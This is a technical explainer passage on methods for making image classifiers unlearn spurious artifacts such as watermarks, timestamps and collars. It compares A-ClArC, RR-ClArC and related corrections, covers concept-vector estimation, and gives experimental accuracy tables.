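The vector $m$ also makes it possible to correct a single class, which A-ClArC cannot do. Setting $m_i$ to 1 for the fish class "tench" and to 0 for the other classes penalizes only the slope of the tench score. When Dreyer and colleagues corrected the timestamp shortcut this way, "digital clock" and other classes that rely on similar features kept their accuracy.

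Here too, the softmax lets the head avoid the penalty without changing its predictions. If a timestamp raises the tench score with a slope of 3 and doesn't affect the other scores, the head could make the tench slope 0 and every other slope $-3$. The penalty would be zero, but the differences between scores, and therefore the predictions, would be the same. The penalty doesn't push the head toward this solution, but the classification loss might, because timestamps still predict "tench" in the training data. Accuracy on timestamped images of other classes would reveal the problem.

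### Logits or log-probabilities

The penalty is computed from the gradient of an output, and RRR and RR-ClArC use different outputs. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked better than probabilities. A probability hardly changes once the network is confident. In the carton and broom example, the difference between the scores has a slope of 6, but when the score for "carton" is 5 higher, its probability is above 99% and has a slope of about 0.04. A penalty on that slope would miss most of the shortcut's effect on the scores.

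They then summed the log-probabilities over all classes, which was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class. But this sum can also hide the model's reliance on the watermark. With two classes, it is $\log p + \log(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. Its slope there is zero however strongly the watermark affects $p$, even though a small change in $p$ at that point changes the prediction.

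Log-probabilities are also poorly suited to correcting a single class, as Dreyer and colleagues point out for the sum. Even the log-probability of one class depends on all the logits. On a photograph that the network confidently recognizes as a clock, the slope of the tench log-probability is roughly the slope of the tench logit minus that of the clock logit. Penalizing it would push the two logit slopes together and so interfere with the clock class, which the correction should leave alone.

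Dreyer and colleagues compared these targets on VGG-16 at various penalty strengths. Logits gave more stable results. Log-probabilities strongly raised clean accuracy on the hand X-rays but did not make the model unlearn the timestamp on ImageNet. Among the logit versions, random signs worked slightly better than a plain sum.

That small advantage is surprising if the plain sum is as weak as the softmax argument suggests. It is probably small because all classes share the first two of VGG-16's three fully connected layers, so a penalty on the summed logits can still weaken hidden features that individual classes use. With a single linear layer after the convolutional part, random signs should matter much more.

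The researchers also tried three ways of turning the slope into a penalty: its absolute value, its square, and the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the CAV. None was significantly better than the others in the experiments, although they differ in theory. The absolute value pushes equally hard however small the slope is, so it can hold a slope at zero where the square lets a little remain. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so shrinking all of a head's scores lowers the other two penalties but not the cosine.

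### A zero slope is a local guarantee

Whether a zero slope means that the head ignores the artifact depends on the head's architecture. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, two of the networks in the experiments, end with average pooling and a single linear layer. If the cut comes just before the pooling, the head is linear, so the gradient is the same for every image. Once every class score has zero slope along the CAV, adding any amount of the CAV to an image's activations leaves the scores unchanged, as under P-ClArC.

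With a nonlinear head, the slope can differ from point to point, and the penalty checks it only at the activations of the training images. A constructed example, which does not come from an experiment, shows what can go wrong. Let $u$ be an image's component along the CAV, and suppose the "carton" score contains the term

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 3),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The term is 0 up to $u = 2$, rises to 1 between 2 and 3, and stays at 1 from there on. If clean images lie near $u = 0$ and watermarked ones near $u = 5$, the slope is zero on all of them. The penalty is therefore zero too, yet the watermark still raises the score by 1. Multiplying the term by 10 would raise the effect to 10 and leave the penalty at zero.

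A-ClArC does test this jump. It moves a clean broom from $u = 0$ to $u = 5$, where the "carton" score is higher, and this changes the classification loss. The change may be small, though, if the broom is easy to recognize by its shape. A-ClArC therefore tests the whole distance only indirectly, through the loss, whereas RR-ClArC tests the response itself but only around each image.

One could combine the two by penalizing the change in output over the full distance. Anders and colleagues already define a measure of this kind to assess sensitivity: the average size of $f(h(x)) - f(x)$ over clean samples, where $h$ is their artifact model. Used as a penalty, it would detect the jump from 0 to 5, but it would require another forward pass through the head.

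Some evidence from pixel-level methods favors larger steps. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) compared gradient penalties with training on images whose irrelevant pixels had been altered. All but one of the perturbation methods matched or beat the penalties on every benchmark, and on two real-world datasets they improved worst-group accuracy by 3 to 10%. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone. These results do not carry over directly to CAVs. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, RR-ClArC did better than A-ClArC on images with the artifact, and penalizing the gradient directly may have mattered more there than the size of the step.

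Real activations are also less neatly separated than the two clusters at 0 and 5. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that a black timestamp on a dark background hardly changes the activations, and a partly visible one may well fall in between. Any image between 2 and 3 has a slope of 1, which the penalty can reduce. The more evenly the images spread along the CAV, the smaller the gaps in which the output can jump without being penalized.

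The portraits with collars show why the slope alone is weak evidence. On EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC reduced the average size of the slope from 1.47 to 0.00, in Dreyer and colleagues' units. The share of heatmap relevance on the collar fell only from 26% to 21%, each with a standard error of almost 3 points. The remaining relevance could come from jumps, from a part of the collar's effect that the CAV misses, or from hair and skin within the area the researchers marked as collar.

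### Can a network hide its reliance?

In a 2022 article, two years before RR-ClArC appeared, Anders and colleagues argued against this type of method. They discussed RRR and a similar penalty, and objected that one can manipulate a network so that its explanations become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. They concluded that adding an explanation term to the loss does not guarantee a change in how the network uses its input. Three of the article's six authors, Anders, Samek and Lapuschkin, later co-authored the RR-ClArC paper.

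The objection is right about guarantees. Predictions on a set of images do not determine the slopes at those images, because a slope also depends on what the network would do at nearby points that no image reaches. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument gives a very simple example, and the head with a hidden jump gives another. Freezing the feature extractor and using random signs rule out some ways of changing the slopes without changing the predictions, but a nonlinear head still allows others.

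The RR-ClArC loss creates a mild incentive for manipulation, even though nobody fine-tuning a carton classifier wants to hide anything. The classification term rewards using the watermark as long as only cartons have it, and the penalty applies to the gradient along the artifact direction only at the training images. A head whose output is flat in that direction at every training image but jumps between them would satisfy both terms. How often ordinary fine-tuning produces such a head is an empirical question.

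Measuring more gradients cannot settle whether the model still relies on the artifact. A TCAV score near 0.5 or a small average slope shows only that the penalty achieved what it directly optimized. A classifier head whose output jumps between the points where the gradient is measured would still pass the test on slope size. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation are more independent of the penalty, but the same objection applies to them, as it does to explanations in general.

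Accuracy on the biased test set shows whether the network still relies on the watermark. A network that does will classify watermarked brooms as cartons, however small its gradient along the artifact direction. For tests that delete pixels and observe the output, Srinivas and Fleuret similarly advise measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy rather than in logits, since logits can change without affecting the prediction.

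RR-ClArC passed this test in all of Dreyer and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned the uncorrected networks for just as long, so extra training does not explain the gain. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the networks' behavior, but only for the artifacts and artifact strengths tested. A hidden jump could still appear with a much brighter image or a bolder timestamp.

Penalizing the slope along a random vector would be a further control. If accuracy on images with the artifact rose just as much, the gain would come from general smoothing rather than from the artifact direction. Anders and colleagues ran such a control for P-ClArC on handwritten digits, after tinting a fifth of each class in a particular color. They then added the tint to the test images. With a CAV computed from the data, the corrected network did better than the original as more of the test images were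 tinted, but with a random vector it did considerably worse in every case.

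## Both methods on four image datasets: accuracy gained and accuracy lost

Dreyer and colleagues made the main direct comparison of A-ClArC and RR-ClArC in 2024, when they published RR-ClArC. They ran both methods, along with P-ClArC and RRR, on four datasets with three networks each (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0), for a total of twelve settings. All three are convolutional networks from the 2010s, so the comparison does not cover vision transformers.

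### The artifacts and the set-up

The researchers planted three of the four artifacts themselves, so they could test the same pictures with and without them.

The Bone Age dataset has 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the network must sort into five age groups. Dreyer and colleagues brightened 20% of the X-rays in the group aged 92 to 137 months, replacing every pixel value $v$ (on a scale from 0 to 255) with $0.7v + 0.3 \cdot 255$. This turns black into dark gray and leaves white unchanged, so the artifact also reduces contrast by 30%.

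ISIC 2019 has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. As the artifact, the researchers wrote a text message into the last three bits of the eight-bit pixel values in 8% of the melanoma images (12.5% for ResNet-18). This changes each value by at most 7 out of 255, so people can hardly see the difference. But the message leaves a regular pattern of faint stripes, because the codes for the letters a to z all start with the same three bits.

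On ImageNet, the researchers printed a timestamp on half of the images of "tench", a freshwater fish. To make the networks more sensitive to the timestamp, they also added it to 0.1% of the training images from all classes and relabeled those images "tench". This added more than 1,000 images, roughly twice the number of real tenches with a timestamp. A network that ignored the timestamp would get the relabeled images wrong in training, so this shortcut is closer to a deliberate backdoor than to the watermark on cartons.

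The fourth artifact, the collar, occurs naturally in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the networks sort into blond and not blond. Only about 6% of the blond portraits include a collar. The researchers used about 33,500 of the 202,599 portraits, including all those labeled as showing a necktie.

The researchers fine-tuned every network for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), including the uncorrected ones and those that later received P-ClArC. All three ClArC methods used the same pattern-CAV, so differences between them come from how each method uses the vector.

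The two methods were tuned less evenly. For RR-ClArC, the researchers tried 22 values of the penalty strength $\lambda$ and picked the best one on validation images. A-ClArC has no $\lambda$, and they describe it as adding the artifact to all samples, which corresponds to $p = 1$. When every sample contains the artifact, a head can keep its dependence on it, so A-ClArC might have done better with a smaller $p$.

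### Accuracy with and without the artifact

The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the clean test set and then on the biased one. The last row is the plain average of the twelve settings.

| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone Age | ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
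| Bone Age | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC | VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
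| CelebA | VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |
| Average | | 80.9 / 53.7 | 79.2 / 64.7 | 79.1 / 72.4 |

On average, A-ClArC raises accuracy on the biased set by 11.0 points and RR-ClArC raises it by 18.7. Both lower accuracy on the clean set by almost the same amount, 1.7 points for A-ClArC and 1.8 for RR-ClArC. The uncorrected networks score about 27 points lower on the biased set than on the clean one. A-ClArC reduces that gap to about 15 points and RR-ClArC to about 7.

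RR-ClArC's advantage over A-ClArC varies a lot between datasets. Averaged over the three networks, its accuracy on the biased set is 13.9 points higher on Bone Age, 10.5 on CelebA and 5.5 on ISIC, but only 1.1 on ImageNet. With the ImageNet timestamps, the methods differ more on the clean set, where A-ClArC loses 1.7 points and RR-ClArC loses 0.1.

The largest clean-accuracy losses are well above the averages. Both methods lose the most on ISIC with EfficientNet-B0, where A-ClArC loses 6.5 points and RR-ClArC loses 5.5. RR-ClArC also loses 4.6 points on CelebA with EfficientNet-B0 and 4.0 on Bone Age with ResNet-18. In that CelebA setting, A-ClArC loses no clean accuracy, but it gains only 2.3 points on portraits with collars, while RR-ClArC gains 19.3.

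Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the artifact turns up in use. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the images have it, spread over the classes as in the biased test set. A correction then raises overall accuracy if

$$q \cdot \text{gain} > (1 - q) \cdot \text{loss}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q > \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{loss} + \text{gain}}.$$

With the average figures, the break-even point is about 9% for RR-ClArC and 13% for A-ClArC. For EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC, it rises to 30% and 40%, respectively. If the artifact still appears with the same class as in training, the shortcut still helps, and correcting the network may lower measured accuracy at any $q$. There would then have to be another reason to correct it, for example that a melanoma diagnosis should not depend on a hidden message.

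Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Dreyer and colleagues report standard errors of about 1 point on Bone Age and ISIC and 0.7 on ImageNet, but mostly between 2 and 3 points on CelebA, so the 4.6-point loss there is uncertain. On Bone Age and ISIC, the errors match those expected from the number of test images alone, so they probably leave out the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. The twelve settings are also not independent, since the three networks in each group share a dataset and an artifact. Still, RR-ClArC has the higher biased accuracy in every row, and its margin on Bone Age is far too large to be sampling error.

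On Bone Age with ResNet-18, the network corrected by RR-ClArC is unexpectedly more accurate on brightened X-rays (74.2%) than on normal ones (71.1%). The difference may be noise, or the chosen $\lambda$ may have suited the brightened images better.

RRR, which penalizes gradients on masked pixels, gains 7.1 points of accuracy on the biased set and loses 0.6 on the clean one, on average. On Bone Age with VGG-16, where its mask covers the whole X-ray, it changes neither accuracy. P-ClArC gains 3.1 points and loses 11.4 on average, but its results vary extremely widely. With VGG-16, it matches RR-ClArC on timestamped images and comes within 0.3 points of it on brightened X-rays. With EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC, its clean accuracy falls from 84.2% to 19.7%.

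### Why clean accuracy falls

In the planted settings, clean test images contain no artifact, so ignoring the artifact cannot by itself lower a network's accuracy on them. According to Dreyer and colleagues, accuracy falls because useful features lie partly along the CAV and the correction suppresses them too. They add that clean accuracy could also rise if fine-tuning leads the network to better features, but RR-ClArC never raised it in these experiments.

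A short calculation shows how much overlap matters. Let $u$ be the difference between the average activations of one class and those of the other classes, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between $u$ and the CAV. A head that ignores the CAV direction can use only the part of $u$ perpendicular to it, whose length is

$$\lVert u \rVert \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}.$$

A modest overlap does little harm, since 95% of the length remains at $\rho = 0.3$, but only 44% remains at $\rho = 0.9$. The head can scale up what is left, but that also amplifies the variation between images of the same class.

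*Reactive Model Correction* measures this overlap on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-rendered birds whose classes differ in parts such as beaks and tails. The researchers placed ten kinds of background object only in pictures of one class, and for EfficientNet-B0 they compared each object's CAV with the average direction of each class. Some cosines were as high as 0.90. Suppressing all ten objects with P-ClArC reduced clean accuracy from 86.6% to 10.7%, about chance level for ten classes.

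*Reactive Model Correction* gives an example of the overlap in the skin photographs, where one natural artifact is the reflection of a bright lamp. Clean photographs with pale skin or white patches also have high activations along the reflection's CAV, and either feature might matter for the diagnosis.

Estimating a CAV can introduce overlap between two features even if the network keeps them separate. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed CAVs for CelebA's 40 labeled attributes and found that attributes which often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones or beards and neckties, get similar vectors. The same could easily happen with collars. If men are more common among blond people with collars than among those without, the collar's CAV will include some features of men's faces and hair, and a head that ignores this CAV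 may have more trouble with hair color.

Their remedy is to compute all the CAVs together and penalize overlap between them:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the usual loss for fitting pattern-CAVs, and each row of $C$ is one CAV. The entries of $CC^\top$ are the pairwise dot products, so the second term is zero only if all the CAVs have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is very large, the vectors become perpendicular but may no longer represent the attributes. After 300 epochs of optimization, Erogullari and colleagues had nearly perpendicular CAVs that still separated images with and without each attribute almost as well as before.

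This helps only if the overlap comes from the choice of images. If the network itself represents collars and men's faces along overlapping directions, a CAV perpendicular to "man" misses part of a collar's effect on the activations. The correction would then be less likely to lower clean accuracy, but it would also remove less of the shortcut.

A three-dimensional example in the supplement to *Reactive Model Correction* suggests why P-ClArC loses so much more clean accuracy than the other two methods with the same CAV, a difference that overlap does not explain. Clean points of class 1 lie around $(0, 8, 0)$ and points of class 2 around $(6, 1, 1)$. Two artifacts move class 1 points to around $(1, 8, 8)$ and $(1, 1, 8)$. The two artifact directions differ only in the second coordinate, so P-ClArC, which suppresses both, fixes that coordinate at its clean average for every point. If that average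 comes from class 1, a typical class 2 point moves to about $(5.8, 8, -0.7)$.

The small network in the example had relied partly on the second coordinate, and many class 2 points now fall on the wrong side of its decision boundary. But the classes are still far apart in the first coordinate, at 5.8 and 0, so further training on the changed points could enable the head to separate them again. P-ClArC does no such training, but in A-ClArC and RR-ClArC the classification loss keeps adjusting the head while the correction takes effect.

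### How strong the penalty should be

In RR-ClArC, the user sets $\lambda$ to choose how much clean accuracy to risk. Dreyer and colleagues varied $\lambda$ over many orders of magnitude on VGG-16. Accuracy on the biased set rose with $\lambda$ up to a turning point and then fell. The artifact's share of the relevance in the heatmaps was lowest near the turning point, and beyond it the heatmaps for X-rays and skin photographs no longer made sense.

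No single value of $\lambda$ worked in every case. For Bone Age, the best value was $10^8$ with VGG-16 and $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ with EfficientNet-B0, 5,000 times as large. The absolute values mean little because they depend on the length of the CAV and the scale of the activations.

The rise is expected because a weak penalty cannot outweigh the shortcut's benefit in training. The researchers attribute the fall to overlap with useful features and to imperfect CAVs, but that is probably only part of the reason. In a linear head, the penalty can at most make every class's weights perpendicular to the CAV. After that, increasing $\lambda$ removes nothing more, so accuracy should level off rather than keep falling.

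Two other mechanisms could turn the plateau into a decline. One is the step size. In a linear head with learning rate $\eta$, a step of ordinary gradient descent on the squared penalty changes the slope $g$ of a class score to

$$(1 - 2\eta\lambda \lVert h \rVert^2)\,g.$$

If $\eta\lambda\lVert h \rVert^2$ is greater than 1, the factor is below $-1$, so each step overshoots and the slope grows. The other mechanism requires a nonlinear head such as VGG-16's, where the network can also reduce the slope by weakening hidden features that many classes share. This harms more than one direction.

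The researchers' plots over time fit this explanation. The network settled after a single epoch with a strong penalty and took longer with a weak one. With a very strong penalty, accuracy kept falling throughout training. A penalty that only removed one direction would stop doing harm once the slope was zero, so the continuing decline suggests wider damage to the head.

### What slopes and heatmaps add

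Dreyer and colleagues also measured reliance on the artifact in two ways that do not use accuracy. One is the TCAV score, for which 0.5 means no consistent effect. The other is the share of a heatmap's relevance that falls on the artifact:

$$R_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\sum_i |R_i M_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|},$$

where $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere. This requires an artifact with a definite place in the image, which leaves the timestamp and the collar. The table gives averages calculated from the reported figures for those six settings.

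| Method | Biased accuracy | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 | Relevance on the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 58.2% | 0.30 | 18.4% |
| A-ClArC | 68.0% | 0.21 | 15.1% |
| RRR | 68.2% | 0.19 | 8.5% |
| RR-ClArC | 73.8% | 0.06 | 10.8% |

RR-ClArC comes closest to a TCAV score of 0.5, as expected, since it penalizes the same slope that TCAV uses. RRR has a similar advantage with the heatmaps, since it penalizes the gradient at the artifact's pixels, and it has the lowest relevance there.

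Neither measure predicts accuracy well. A-ClArC and RRR are equally accurate on the biased sets, although RRR leaves little more than half as much relevance on the artifact. On ImageNet with EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC raised accuracy on the biased set from 53.2% to 69.9%, only 0.9 points below RR-ClArC. Yet A-ClArC's TCAV score was still 0.90, and the timestamp's share of relevance had not fallen (18.6% before and 18.9% after).

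The average size of the slopes partly explains this case. A-ClArC cut it by more than half, but the TCAV score stayed high because most slopes kept their sign. The heatmap result is harder to explain. Some relevance will always fall on the timestamp's pixels, since they cover part of the picture, and relevance can count against a class as well as for it. A network might therefore respond to the timestamp as strongly as before, but in a way that no longer changes the predicted class.

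### Correcting one class and sparing the others

RR-ClArC can limit its penalty to one class through the vector $m$. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether unlearning the timestamp only for "tench" avoids harming classes that depend on digits and text.

To find those classes, they added the timestamp to images of all classes and recorded how much each class score rose. For each network, they selected the 20 classes with the largest increase. With VGG-16, these included "web site", "comic book", "scoreboard", "menu" and "digital clock". "Carton" was on the lists for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, which fits with the text on many of its training images. A few of the selected classes, such as "bathing cap", have no obvious connection to text.

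They then corrected the networks and compared accuracy on clean images of the selected classes with accuracy on clean images generally. With VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC significantly reduced accuracy on the selected classes. RR-ClArC and RRR did not when they penalized only "tench". When the researchers applied RR-ClArC's penalty to all classes, it did about as much harm as A-ClArC and P-ClArC. Restricting the penalty to one class therefore prevented the drop.

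This kind of harm hardly changes overall clean accuracy. Twenty classes are 2% of ImageNet's 1,000, so if their accuracy fell by 10 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points. A correction can therefore show almost no loss in the main table and still make the network much less useful to someone who wants to recognize clocks and scoreboards.

The other networks gave similar results, except that P-ClArC raised accuracy in the selected classes on ResNet-18. Dreyer and colleagues explain that P-ClArC moves an image toward the artifact if its component along the CAV is below the clean average. A small shift toward the timestamp artifact can help the network recognize a menu or a scoreboard.

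This test used only clean images, so it shows that correcting one class spares the others, but not how completely it removes the shortcut.

### Correcting only when the artifact appears

Reactive ClArC, also from 2024, limits harm to other features without any fine-tuning. It first runs the image through the unmodified network and checks a condition. If the condition holds, it applies P-ClArC's projection and runs the head again. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, that a small linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations, or both.

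*Reactive Model Correction* reports a test on ISIC photographs with three natural artifacts: band-aids, skin markers and reflections. The uncorrected ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 83.3%. P-ClArC reduced it to 61.0%, while Reactive ClArC with both conditions lowered it only to 83.0%.

However, applying the correction cautiously can limit its benefit. With a reflection on every test image, the uncorrected network reached 50.1% accuracy and Reactive ClArC with both conditions reached 50.3%, so in this case it avoided the harm but brought almost no benefit. Reactive ClArC worked better with the predicted class as its only condition, reaching 59.5% on the images with reflections and losing no accuracy on the clean ones.

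The same idea could work with RR-ClArC. A network could keep its original head and use the corrected head only when the condition holds. The two heads could share one feature extractor, since fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

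## How well the artifact direction must be estimated

A-ClArC and RR-ClArC can act only on the part of an artifact that the CAV captures. A regression CAV can miss much of the artifact, because a linear classifier can be very accurate even when its weights point well away from the change that the artifact causes.

### Why the best separator points elsewhere

Suppose one neuron responds to the watermark and also to bright backgrounds, while a second neuron responds only to bright backgrounds. The first neuron alone is a noisy watermark detector. A good classifier gives the second neuron a negative weight, which cancels the background's effect on the first. The second neuron therefore gets a large entry in the CAV, even though adding a watermark doesn't change its activation.

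The formulas show where this comes from. Let $A$ be a table with one row of activations per image, and let $t$ be the list of artifact labels. Ridge regression, a common way to compute a regression CAV, predicts the labels from the activations:

$$\min_{h,\,b}\ \lVert t - Ah - \mathbf 1 b\rVert^2 + \kappa \lVert h\rVert^2.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly large weights are penalized. Lasso, logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs, which separate two groups by the widest possible gap) use other losses but also predict the label from all activations together.

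The pattern-CAV comes from the reverse problem, predicting the activations from the label:

$$\min_{h,\,b}\ \lVert A - t h^\top - \mathbf 1 b^\top\rVert_F^2, \qquad h = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\, n}\sum_{x,\,t} (a(x) - \bar a)(t - \bar t).$$

The solution is the covariance between activations and labels, divided by the variance $\sigma_t^2$ of the labels. Each neuron has its own regression, so one neuron can't be used to cancel the noise in another. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) took this distinction from brain imaging, where researchers had the same problem when they interpreted classifier weights as maps of brain activity.

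A made-up example with two neurons gives a sense of the size of the error. The artifact shifts the activations by $(1, 0)$. Everything else that varies between images counts as noise, with variance 1 in each neuron and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The best linear separator is the inverse of the noise covariance times the shift:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

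The cosine between $(1, -0.8)$ and the true direction, $(1, 0)$, is $1/\sqrt{1.64} \approx 0.78$, an angle of about 39 degrees. Yet $(1, -0.8)$ is the better classifier. The artifact shifts the dot product with either vector by 1, but the noise in that dot product has a standard deviation of only 0.6 for $(1, -0.8)$, against 1 for $(1, 0)$. If the two groups are equally large and their activations are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 80% of images correctly with $(1, -0.8)$ and 69% with $(1, 0)$. The pattern-CAV recovers $(1, 0)$, apart from sampling error, because the noise has the same average in both groups.

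Pahde and colleagues prove the general two-dimensional case for logistic regression and SVMs. They add noise along a line at an angle $\tau$ to the second axis, on top of equal noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and find that the favored separator has the slope

$$-\frac{\sin\tau \cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/8$, this is $-0.8$, as in the example. The separator is correct only if the noise line is parallel or perpendicular to the artifact direction.

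Differences in scale between neurons cause a further error. If someone multiplies one neuron's activations by 10, the artifact's effect on that neuron and the neuron's entry in the pattern-CAV also grow tenfold. Unpenalized logistic regression instead divides the neuron's weight by 10, since the score must stay the same. If the artifact direction and the weights were both $(1, 1)$ before, they are now $(10, 1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.2. Rescaling the activations before fitting improved the regression CAVs in Pahde and colleagues' tests, but they still aligned less well than pattern-CAVs.

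As $\kappa$ grows, however, the ridge regression solution turns toward the covariance between activations and labels, which is the direction of the pattern-CAV. In the two-neuron example, a penalty as large as the noise variance changes the direction to $(1, -0.4)$ and raises the cosine to 0.93. But people usually tune $\kappa$ for classification accuracy, which gives them no reason to choose a value that large.

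### What the error does to each correction

Suppose RR-ClArC uses the separator $(1, -0.8)$ as its CAV. A head with slopes $(0.8, 1)$ has a penalty of zero, since $0.8 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0.8 = 0$, but its score rises by 0.8 when the artifact shifts the activations by $(1, 0)$.

A head that originally relied on the artifact alone has slopes $(1, 0)$. Removing the component along the CAV changes them to about $(0.39, 0.49)$. The response to the artifact falls by 61%, but the head now also responds to the second neuron, which it previously ignored. In a real network, that neuron could encode a background feature. A poor CAV can therefore leave part of the shortcut in place and also make the predictions noisier.

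A-ClArC adds the wrong artifact. If clean images average $(0, 0)$ and artifact images average $(1, 0)$, the CAV version of the artifact model moves an average clean image to about $(0.61, -0.49)$. This is only 61% of the real artifact's shift in the first neuron, and it also changes the second neuron, which the real artifact does not affect. Fine-tuning trains the head to ignore this incorrect shift. A head with slopes $(0.8, 1)$ does so by giving the shifted image the same score as the clean one, but the real artifact still raises its score.

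Using the leftover response then still lowers the training loss, because only the biased class has the real artifact. The reduction is small in this example, since the artifact shifts activations along $(0.8, 1)$ by only 0.8, compared with a noise standard deviation of 1.7.

The sideways movement can also do harm. If the second neuron helps tell goldfish from brooms, either correction can make the head less sensitive to a feature it needs.

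### How far real CAVs are from the artifact direction

Researchers can measure a planted artifact's true direction by running each image through the feature extractor with and without the artifact and subtracting the outputs. Dreyer and colleagues did this in 2024 for their three planted artifacts and compared the average change over all images with each kind of CAV. On VGG-16, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for pattern-CAVs and below 0.6 for CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed a similar trend.

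In the earlier calculation, a cosine of 0.9 left 19% of the response to the real artifact and a cosine of 0.6 left 64%, so the difference between the two kinds of CAV matters.

The average change is a lenient standard, however, because a network processes one image at a time. Dreyer and colleagues also computed the cosine for each image and averaged the results. These averages were generally lower, though pattern-CAVs often scored twice as high as the others. Adding the artifact hardly changes some images, such as X-rays that are already bright, and may affect others differently. No single vector can match all of these changes, however well it is estimated.

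Pahde and colleagues repeated the measurement at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They used the X-rays, skin photographs with a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images, and a version of FunnyBirds in which exactly one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defines each class. Pattern-CAVs aligned better with the true direction at every layer, but SVM-CAVs separated the two groups of images better. The same trade-off appeared in ResNet, ResNeXt, ReXNet and EfficientNet models. They also found that regression CAVs deviated most in the neurons whose activations varied most, as the scaling argument predicts.

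Regression CAVs are still useful for detection, such as the artifact check in Reactive ClArC, because they separate images better. Pahde and colleagues also recommend them where separation matters more than direction.

### What a better direction gains under RR-ClArC

Better alignment also led to better corrections. When Dreyer and colleagues ran RR-ClArC on VGG-16 with each kind of CAV, the pattern-CAV gave the highest accuracy on the biased test set for all three planted artifacts.

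Pahde and colleagues extended this comparison to more networks, including a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and processes them with the attention mechanism used in language models. The table shows percent accuracy after correction with RR-ClArC, measured on images that all contain the planted artifact. The last row is the unweighted average.

| Artifact | Network | Uncorrected | Lasso | Ridge | Logistic | SVM | Pattern |
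|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (X-rays) | VGG-16 | 50 | 55 | 61 | 63 | 70 | 75 |
| Brightness (X-rays) | ResNet-50 | 48 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 59 |
| Brightness (X-rays) | EfficientNet-B0 | 46 | 70 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Brightness (X-rays) | ViT | 38 | 39 | 48 | 62 | 48 | 61 |
| Timestamp (skin) | VGG-16 | 28 | 30 | 31 | 37 | 36 | 69 |
| Timestamp (skin) | ResNet-50 | 51 | 58 | 58 | 69 | 68 | 71 |
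| Timestamp (skin) | EfficientNet-B0 | 55 | 64 | 67 | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| Timestamp (skin) | ViT | 67 | 67 | 66 | 72 | 61 | 73 |
| Average | | 48 | 55 | 57 | 63 | 60 | 69 |

The pattern-CAV is best or tied for best in seven of the eight rows, and significantly ahead in four. It leads logistic regression by 7 points on average, but by only about 3 without the row for the timestamp on VGG-16, where it is 32 points ahead. On the vision transformer, the two are practically level. A well-estimated direction was therefore essential in one case and a modest help in most others. It also isn't enough by itself, since ResNet-50 remained at 59% on brightened X-rays even with the pattern-CAV.

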